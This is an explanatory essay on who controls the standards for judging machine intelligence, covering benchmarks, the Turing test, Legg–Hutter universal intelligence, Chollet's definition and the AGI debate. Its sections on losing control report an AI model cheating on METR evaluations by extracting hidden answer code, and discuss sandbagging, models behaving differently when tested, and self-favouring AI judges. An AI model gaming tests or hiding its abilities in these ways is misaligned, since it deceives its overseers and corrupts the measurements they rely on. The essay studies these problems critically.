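# Human control over the standards for judging machine intelligence, and the possibility of AI minds unlike our own

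## What does it mean to control the standards for judging machine intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that typically require human intelligence, such as writing text or translating speech. So far people have decided which of these systems count as intelligent, and how intelligent they are. They choose a definition, write questions, mark the answers and set the passing score. It is unclear whether people will keep this role, because the leading systems now match or exceed experts on many standard examinations, and researchers have begun to use AI systems to mark the work of other AI systems. People who discuss this subject often also ask whether a capable AI could have a mind that humans cannot recognise, and whether it could pursue goals without regard to human welfare.

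### Basic terms

Most of the systems at issue contain a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue a passage one word or part of a word at a time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, describes how an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the model's many simple processing units when it makes a mistake in training. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Predicting the next word well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, a point that Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, takes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google.

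Developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to make desirable outputs more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The reward may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In either case, the reward is only a measure of what the developer wants, and a model can learn to increase it without doing what the developer wants. In the opinion article *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu attributes cheating, overconfidence and flattery of users to this problem.

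Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This can improve accuracy on complex problems and give a reader some indication of how the model reached its answer.

An agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. It can create files, use websites or pass work to other agents, with little or no human supervision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the term has no widely accepted definition, but most uses share the core idea of pursuing a goal over many steps. The harness is the software around the model during a test, which supplies its tools and memory and limits its attempts.

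A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key and a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare systems, and they usually publish the scores in a ranking. Benchmarks have had large effects on the field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on an American defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 contributed to a long decline in funding, and a neural network's success on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 started the current boom.

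Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. People disagree about its exact definition and about whether it already exists. Some of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish how many things a system can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do little else, while the first large language models did many things badly.

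A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it is free to choose. A locksmith can open a neighbour's front door, but a locksmithing exam does not test whether he would. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues define misalignment, the tendency of an AI to act against human intentions or values, as a propensity.

### The parts of a standard

A standard is everything used to judge a system's intelligence from its behaviour. A full standard has a definition of what the test is meant to measure, a set of tasks, a human baseline (the measured performance of people on the same tasks), a scoring rule and a pass mark. A benchmark supplies some of these but rarely all of them. Someone must also have the authority to revise each part of the standard.

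The definition comes first because the other parts depend on it. *Benchmarking Culture*, the summary of a conference talk, describes evaluation as measuring the gap between what people have said they expect of a system and what it does. Without a stated expectation, there is nothing to measure against. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses mathematical ability as an example. A software engineer may want to know whether a model's sums are accurate enough for one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare the model with human thinking. Each purpose needs its own definition and test. Benchmark designers often skip this step. Branford and Kraft cite *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition or none.

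Any test of machine intelligence uses only a sample of possible tasks. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compare a test of "general" ability to a museum in a children's story that claims to exhibit everything in the world. Any real collection is finite, and somebody chose what to include. A high score therefore shows mastery of the chosen tasks, and concluding that the system has general ability requires a separate argument.

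The human baseline depends on which people took the test and on what the examiners measured. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates a programming task by how long a human programmer needs to complete it, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* reports that about two thirds of the papers it reviewed presented none.

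A scoring rule turns answers into a number, and a pass mark sets how high that number must be to support a verdict. The pass mark is often vague. For example, "Humanity's Last Exam", which introduces a benchmark of expert-level questions, states that "high accuracy" on the benchmark would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions of that kind.

An invented test of ten questions shows how much the verdict depends on each part. In its first version, six questions are word problems and four are about drawings. Fifty members of the public score six on average. An AI system scores seven by answering all the word problems and one drawing question correctly, and the examiners declare it intelligent. Each row of the table changes only one part. The human average stays at six except in the row that changes it.

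| Part | First version | Changed version | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Intelligence is solving problems that people find hard | The problems must also be new to the solver; two of the system's right answers were in its training text | 5 against 6: fail |
| Tasks | Six word problems, four drawings | Four word problems, six drawings; the system gets both new drawings wrong | 5 against 6: fail |
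| Human baseline | Fifty members of the public, average 6 | Fifty engineers, average 9 | 7 against 9: fail |
| Scoring rule | One point for each right answer | A point only if the answer stays right when the examiner rewords the question; the system slips twice | 5 against 6: fail |
| Pass mark | At least the human average | At least 9 out of 10 | 7 out of 10: fail |

The system is the same in every row. Whoever has the authority to revise the test decides which row applies, and a developer with that authority could choose the row after seeing the answers.

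In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it had cheated in some of its attempts, among other things by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working hours) that a model completes half the time. According to *The Automated Understudy*, a newsletter essay, METR's figure was about 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures, about 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, and they differ only in how the cheating was treated.

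### What control requires

People control a standard if they can set each of its parts, check that the examiners applied it, and revise it for reasons they themselves understand.

This definition draws on a debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop, but lacks the information and the options to influence what happens. The paper proposes two conditions for control, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and operation to understand the system well enough to answer for the outcome.

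Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, extends both conditions from morality to knowledge. On his account, a scientific method is under control when it responds to the standards that a community of scientists accepts and when some of those scientists can trace how it produced its result. The polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory method of copying DNA, meets both conditions because biologists can check each step against accepted standards and explain how the steps led to the final product. For tests of intelligence, tracking means that the verdict depends on the standard people set, and tracing means that somebody can explain how the answers led to the verdict. Controlling the standard also requires the power to revise it, since people who could trace an old test's verdicts perfectly but could not replace the test would only be administering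 its standard.

Ratti treats control as a matter of degree and separates it from success. Both points apply to the standards for judging machine intelligence. An examiner who can verify eight answers in ten has more control than one who can verify two, and people may have full control of a bad test. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. People don't lose control when this happens, as long as they can still write a harder benchmark and mark it.

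The definition leaves open which people must be in control. Acemoglu asks the same of AI companies that promise to align their systems with human objectives: "Which humans? Whose objectives?" *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a philosophical version of the problem, which arises if a system must track good reasons. On one view, whatever improves the world gives everyone a reason to act, so a good reason is a reason for anyone. If so, the fact that a system tracks good reasons does not show whose reasons it tracks or who is responsible for the system. Anyone who claims that a standard of intelligence is under human control should therefore say which humans control it. If only a company's staff can set and revise the test for its product, the standard is under human control, but the public, regulators and rival researchers have no control over it.

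### How people can lose control

People can lose control of a standard by delegating the judging. Suppose the examiners of the ten-question test ask a language model to do the marking. Its marks agree with theirs for a year, so they stop reading the papers. They could still check, but because they don't, they may not notice if the marks later drift. Bengio and colleagues use "automation bias" for the habit of relying on automated systems without enough scrutiny, and "passive loss of control" for cases where such reliance spreads until it undermines human control of important decisions. Examiners can delegate the marking and keep control if they continue to check it, as a school does when it hires outside markers and regularly re-marks a sample of the papers they marked.

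Re-marking a sample does not help if the ten questions are so hard that no examiner can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems warns that researchers are running out of ways to test models whose abilities exceed those of human evaluators. An AI judge (a model that marks the output of other models, or its own) could replace the human examiner, but such judges are biased in their own favour. Statisticians can correct part of the bias with a small number of answers that people have marked. Hardt points out that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would. The correction can therefore reduce human marking by at most half, and somebody still has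 to know the right answers. The difficulty is less severe for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, such as factoring a large number, where anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors.

The system under test may also influence its own score. It might find the answer key on the computer where the test runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in effect. It might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, or deliberately perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *The Automated Understudy* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, as reporting in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. In such cases the score will not measure what the examiners intended, even if they know every answer and mark every paper by hand. People kept a good deal of control in the GPT-5.6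 Sol case because METR noticed the cheating, reported it and declined to express confidence in the result. They would have lost that control if the cheating had gone unnoticed.

### Three claims that can be true separately

The claim that humans may lose control of the standards is about people and their institutions. A second claim is that an AI may have an alien mind, with concepts, reasoning or motives that humans cannot adequately map onto their own. A third is that an AI may have indifferent goals, in which human welfare has no weight, positive or negative. Each of these claims can be true without the others, though popular accounts tend to present them as a single danger.

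People can lose control of the standards for judging machine intelligence even if the AI judge has neither an alien mind nor indifferent goals. For example, a ministry might let an AI judge certify all new AI systems. The judge might reason in ways any official could follow and give full weight to the public's welfare. Yet over ten years the ministry could dismiss its examiners, until nobody remembers how to write or mark the tests.

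Suppose a medical AI sorts tumours by concepts no doctor can translate, and gives proper weight to patients' welfare. Doctors check each diagnosis against a tissue sample, and they set and revise the error rate they will accept. The AI's mind may be alien, but its goals are benign and humans still control the standard. Part of this case is close to present practice. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose work Ratti discusses, holds that neural networks build internal representations which humans sometimes cannot translate into their own terms, and concludes that machine learning may displace scientists from the centre of science. Ratti accepts much of the premise but resists the conclusion, because scientists can keep meaningful control over other important components of such systems.

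An AI could have indifferent goals without being otherwise hard for people to judge. Imagine a trading agent that plans as an ambitious human trader would and explains its plans in plain English, but gives no weight to the people its trades ruin. Its examiners write the tests, verify the marks and easily read its reasoning. They find it highly intelligent but refuse to release it. The high score and the refusal are consistent because the score measures the agent's capability, while the refusal is based on its propensity to disregard the people it harms.

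These cases show only that the claims are logically independent. One condition could still make another more likely. Examiners would find it harder to check an alien mind's reasoning, and an agent with indifferent goals might have a reason to influence its score if a good result gave it more freedom to act. Each such link needs its own evidence. Finding that no examiner can mark a system's mathematics, for example, would not be evidence about its goals.

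## Can intelligence be defined without humans as the yardstick?

Most definitions of machine intelligence compare the machine with people. This is convenient because people are the least disputed example of intelligence, but it may underrate a machine with abilities people lack and overrate one that can do little besides copy people. Several researchers have therefore tried to define intelligence in a way that applies equally to a person, an octopus and a computer.

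### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing avoided defining intelligence. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing argued that if common usage determined what the words meant, an opinion poll could settle the answer. He considered this absurd and replaced the question with a game.

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most people know today, the Turing test, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The typed messages hide the players' bodies and voices, so the machine isn't judged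 on whether it looks or sounds human.

Turing raised an objection to his own imitation game. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. A machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and lose because of the difference. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that if someone can nevertheless construct a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

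The reply works only for machines that pass. It treats passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so when a machine fails, the interrogator cannot tell whether the machine does not think or thinks in some other way.

The game can also reward a machine for hiding what it can do. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks the player to add 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that gave the right answer instantly would have been easier to identify. People can fail for similar reasons. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) mentions a contest in which judges mistook a human for a machine. One judge explained that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

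### French's seagull test

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed with Turing that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but objected that the test detects only human intelligence. In his parable, the only flying animals known on a Nordic island are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they watch a seagull and an inventor's machine on two radar screens. They certify that the machine can fly only if they can never tell the two apart. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers admit that failing proves nothing, because the test detects only the way a Nordic seagull flies.

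French supported the comparison with what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people acquire by living in the world. An interrogator might ask how plausible "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear and as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people find the first plausible and the second ridiculous, because the word brings to mind "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly". The interrogator could collect ratings from a group of people the day before, then pick the player whose answers are closer to the group's average. French thought a machine would need to have lived a human life to match those answers. He added that a person with eyes on their knees would have different associations about bicycles and crowded hallways and might also fail the test, although nobody thinks the position of the eyes has anything to do with intelligence.

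French argued that examiners could not simply ban such questions, because any good test of intelligence has to include analogies and categories, and people use the same network of associations to answer questions about these. The answer to even an ordinary-looking question such as "Rate pens as weapons" depends on a lifetime of experience with pens and weapons.

Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a computer without a body could answer subcognitive questions using statistics about text. His program counted how often words occurred together in 350 million web pages. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, found that the program failed even on simple questions because it did not account for context or the relations between words. Language models learn much richer patterns from text, and some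 have since passed for human in versions of the game, as a later section describes. If a machine that has never tasted a strawberry can pass, French overestimated how hard the test is. His parable is unaffected because it concerns the machines that fail.

French concluded that the field needed a theory of intelligence in general more than it needed another test.

### A definition without humans

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt at such a theory. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts, looked for common features, and arrived at a definition of their own: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

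Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Rewards make it possible to test an agent that can't understand instructions, as in animal research, where a trainer gives a dog food when it does the right thing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

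The agent's overall score combines its results in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described only by the actions it chooses after each possible history of the interaction |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All the environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
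| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes environment μ on a chosen reference machine |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of program length |
| Σ | The sum of everything that follows it |
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of agent π |

The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing one is like choosing a programming language. K, the Kolmogorov complexity, measures how simple something is. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.

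The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight to reward agents that apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next number, but an intelligence test would mark 58 as wrong.

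The measure ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher, since it can learn a little in almost any environment. Humans are just another kind of agent under this measure, and Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, and that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

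No computer can calculate the exact score, because no program can find K in every case. The two authors accept this and offer the formula as a definition that practical tests could approximate. They also accept that the formula measures only behaviour. An agent that was clever in some abstract sense but pursued no objective would score badly, but they consider such intelligence unobservable and of no practical consequence.

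### How the reference machine changes the ranking

An invented example with two environments, A and B, shows how much an agent's score depends on the reference machine. Agent 1 can expect a reward of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, while Agent 2 can expect 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. On one reference machine, the shortest program is 2 bits long for A and 5 bits for B, so A has a weight of 1/4 and B has a weight of 1/32. Agent 1 then scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.228. On another machine, the two lengths are swapped.

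| Program lengths | Weight of A | Weight of B | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K(A) = 2, K(B) = 5 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.228 | 0.075 | Agent 1 |
| K(A) = 5, K(B) = 2 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.053 | 0.206 | Agent 2 |

Each agent behaves the same way in both rows. Agent 1 is ahead by 0.7 in environment A and behind by 0.7 in environment B, so the agent that does better in the environment with the shorter program wins.

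The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine can affect K. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program. If the longer of the two programs for translating between a pair of machines is c bits long, the machines' values of K for the same object differ by at most c. This difference hardly matters for long programs. A trillion random digits will be complex on both machines, even if c is a thousand. The theorem also means that a method of predicting a sequence of data makes at most a fixed number of extra errors when the machine is changed, however long the sequence.

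It gives much less protection to a ranking of agents. The shortest programs get most of the weight in the formula, so changing their lengths by a few bits can change the scores a lot. A difference of c bits can multiply or divide a weight by 2^c. In the example, c only needs to be 3, which changes each weight by a factor of 8. The theorem guarantees that a ranking will survive a change of machine only if one agent's score is more than 2^(2c) times the other's, or 64 times when c = 3. Agent 1's lead in the first row is only about threefold. With a translation program of 100 bits, a single weight could change by a factor of about 10^30.

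Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. They also state in the same paper that the measure depends on no subjective criteria, which is hard to reconcile with that admission.

Hutter later co-wrote a much more pessimistic analysis, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). It examines AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all possible environments, giving more weight to simple ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure only if the agent and the examiner use the same reference machine.

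Their proof shows how an examiner could rig the measure against AIXI. The examiner looks up the first action AIXI would take and designs an environment where that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. The examiner then chooses a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight and spreads the remaining 1% over all the environments as before. AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The weights still meet the formal requirements, because every environment has some weight and the total does not exceed 1.

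An examiner can also rig the measure in an agent's favour. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that always does nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which the agent scores as close to the maximum as the examiner likes. The construction uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows its usual rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks that rule. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

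Leike and Hutter built these machines to produce absurd results and call the machines unnatural. Their proofs do not show that two ordinary machines would give very different results for familiar systems. But excluding the unnatural machines requires a definition of a natural one, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. One attempt relied on finding a stable average over all machines, but it turned out that no such average exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

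Other critics reject the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does not accept Occam's razor as the basis for a definition of intelligence. If an agent has to live in a complicated world, good results in simple imaginary worlds may be a poor guide to how well it will do.

### Chollet's case for a human scope

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty and proposes openly choosing a human frame of reference. He first separates intelligence from skill. When a person plays chess well, observers can infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used general abilities to learn it. The inference fails for a machine, because its developers may have given it the skill in a way that no person could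 acquire it.

According to Chollet, developers can give a system skill without intelligence by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. His example of the second is OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

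Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The measure is relative to a scope of tasks, the system's prior knowledge and experience, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. They would score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, unless it needed fewer games because its developers had already programmed the strategy into it.

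Legg and Hutter exclude efficiency from their definition, which seems to conflict with this, but the efficiency they exclude is how economically an agent uses computing resources. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. An agent that learns from little experience collects more reward, so it scores higher on their measure too. The two definitions differ more on prior knowledge, which Chollet discounts and Legg and Hutter do not. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, criticises Chollet more mildly. It doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

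Chollet proposes limiting the scope to tasks within human experience. Part of his argument rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each counted equally. A method can do better than chance only if it suits some problems more than others. Legg and Hutter argue that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not count all environments equally. Both sides can be right, since the theorem shows that a ranking needs unequal weights, which Legg and Hutter supply.

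Chollet also compares intelligence with physical fitness. If researchers tested many people at sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and throwing, the results would be correlated, and the researchers could calculate a general fitness factor. A high score would not mean that someone could cope with any physical task in the universe, since no human body can function on the surface of Venus. Chollet believes that human intelligence is also specialised, although it reaches far beyond the problems it evolved to solve. Intelligence tests don't reveal this specialisation because they contain only tasks that people can do, and because psychologists validate them against things people value, such as success at school.

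There is also a practical reason to limit a definition of intelligence to environments that matter to humans. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that agents with a lot of built-in knowledge about the Earth will outperform AIXI here. Nobody would want AIXI to drive their car, even though it would outperform a self-driving system in environments unrelated to driving.

Chollet's own evidence reveals a weakness in his proposal. He notes that people have often failed to recognise intelligence in animals and in humans from other cultures, and that they do not count an octopus's camouflage as intelligent because it does not look like anything people do. A test with a human scope would repeat that error with a machine whose strengths lay elsewhere. This may be acceptable if the purpose is to find out how useful a machine will be to people, but it is a serious defect if the purpose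 is to discover every kind of capable system, including those with abilities that nobody thought to test. Chollet's own series of tests, ARC-AGI, is based on his definition, and a later section covers its results.

### One test for every kind of subject

Universal psychometrics is an attempt to measure the mental abilities of any system, whether a person, an animal, a machine or a group, on one scale. The computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed it as an extension of psychometrics, the branch of psychology that designs intelligence tests. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) explains that ordinary IQ tests don't suit machines, mainly because a program can score well on them without being intelligent. In 2003, Dowe and a colleague wrote a very small program that scored relatively well on many IQ tests.

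In a universal test, the task stays the same for every subject and only the interface changes. The examiner might present the same pattern to a person as letters, to an ape as coloured lights and to a program as numbers. The interface must not reveal part of the answer or hide part of the question. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo illustrate the interface's importance with the case of Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People using the wrong interface assumed that she was in a vegetative state, until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking.

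The approach also grades difficulty without relying on people. Conventional test designers judge a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong. Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-test calculates it from the length and running time of the programs that generate each pattern. Including running time makes the difficulty computable, unlike K. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between the sequences a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g.

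A later test design gives the subject interactive environments, starting with very simple ones, and adjusts their complexity and speed to the subject's performance. The score depends on how far the subject gets. Researchers built a simplified prototype and gave the same exercises to humans and basic learning programs, using a different interface for each. The humans did not clearly do better than the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this to mean that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly", and suggested several causes, including overly simple patterns and the lack of any social behaviour.

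They may well be right, since the prototype had limitations unrelated to who won. But their reaction shows how hard it is to do without the human yardstick. They had removed people from the task, the interface and the grading of difficulty, yet still expected a valid test to place people above simple programs. Legg and Hutter were at least willing to consider that humans might not do especially well. If that is possible, researchers need another way to tell a surprising discovery from a faulty test, and neither approach yet provides one.

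### Whether any definition removes the choice

The Legg–Hutter formula shows that intelligence can be defined without comparing anything to a human, but somebody still has to choose the reference machine. People also have to choose a scope of tasks for Chollet's definition, and a set of environments and a rule for combining the results for universal psychometrics.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. Ranking agents by that test would avoid choosing weights, so the result wouldn't depend on a reference machine, but the test never ranks one agent above another. If one agent does better than another somewhere, there must be a situation in which they act differently. Some computable environment leads both agents to that situation, then rewards the weaker agent's choice forever and gives the other nothing.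 The weaker agent does better there, so neither is better everywhere. Ranking agents by how they perform across environments therefore requires weights or some limit on the environments that count.

Once examiners have limited the environments, some rankings hold however those environments are weighted. In the example with A and B, a third agent that scored 0.95 in A and 0.85 in B would beat both of the others whatever the program lengths. That result would depend only on the decision to test A and B. Examiners can see how much their choice of weights matters by repeating a comparison with several reasonable sets of weights and reporting whether the order changes. If it does, the ranking reflects the examiners' priorities as well as the systems' abilities.

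The formulas would work just as well if an AI system, rather than a person, chose the reference machine, the scope or the weights. Human control of the definition therefore depends on people continuing to make these choices.

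## Is it fair to judge today's AI by human standards?

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They believe that many people deny this because of anthropocentric bias, which means applying human standards to a non-human system without justification. Critics replied that the commentary had lowered the standard and ignored good reasons for treating machines differently from people. The opposite of anthropocentric bias is anthropomorphic bias, which means crediting a system with human qualities on too little evidence.

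### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson, who described the argument for their university, explains that they look for both breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning doing well in those areas rather than engaging with them superficially.

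They then argue that a generally intelligent system does not need to be perfect, because experts make mistakes too, or to master every task, because no individual person does. They also do not require it to work like a human brain or to surpass people.

The next step concerns evidence. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, Chen and colleagues point out that people do not look inside each other's heads to check for understanding. They infer intelligence from behaviour, and no single test is decisive. The commentary applies the same method to machines and sorts the evidence into three levels:

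| Level | What it demands | Met by leading models, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make | Not required |

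They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

Much of the commentary answers objections. Models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays no worse than one who took one year. Models do not set their own goals, but an oracle that answered every question correctly, and only when asked, would still be intelligent. Models have no bodies, but people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio.

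Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had reached the same conclusion earlier, comparing language models with ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose.

### Benchmarks, bodies and look-up tables

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that success on benchmarks is not the same as the flexibility that "AGI" originally meant. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train their models on the benchmark itself or on similar material. They cite medical studies in which models still answered accurately when key information was missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the data. Models that can answer without that information have probably found a shortcut.

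They also mention estimates that AI will add little to economic productivity. This is weaker evidence, because productivity depends on prices and on how quickly firms change their habits, and Chen and colleagues do not treat profitability as part of intelligence.

Their other main objection concerns how a system reaches its answers. In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was sparse or contradictory, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that people and models can reach similar answers by judging in different ways.

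The two objections do not fit together well, because the first is that tests should cover a wider range of behaviour and the second is that behaviour is not enough. Quattrociocchi and colleagues present Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard, but that definition is based only on behaviour. The news study supports the first objection better than the second, since unjustified confidence is a kind of behaviour that a test rewarding appropriate doubt would detect.

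Other critics accuse Chen and colleagues of inconsistency. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, notes that they define AGI by the tasks humans can do and then reject the requirement of a body as anthropocentric. Some human tasks involve movement, so a disembodied alien could be intelligent without having AGI in their sense. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short online reply, similarly complains that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Another commenter, Will Conner, adds that people may require a body for general intelligence because they think an intelligent system has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not because they think human bodies are special.

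Chen and colleagues could reasonably reply that moving a limb is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows for exceptions. But either reply involves choosing what belongs in the human standard. The charge of anthropocentric bias cannot settle that choice, because a definition that refers to human tasks is already anthropocentric.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, objects to the definition itself. He imagines a table that lists every possible typed message with a good reply beside it. A program that only looked up replies could do any task that involves typing, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible messages of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says it doesn't matter, because the example shows that good output and intelligence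 are different things.

Maudlin is right that the informal definition fails if taken literally. The example of a system that has stored a reply to every message is a weaker objection to the claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. No real system can store that many replies, so it must have some method for handling new messages, and examiners can test how well that method works. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

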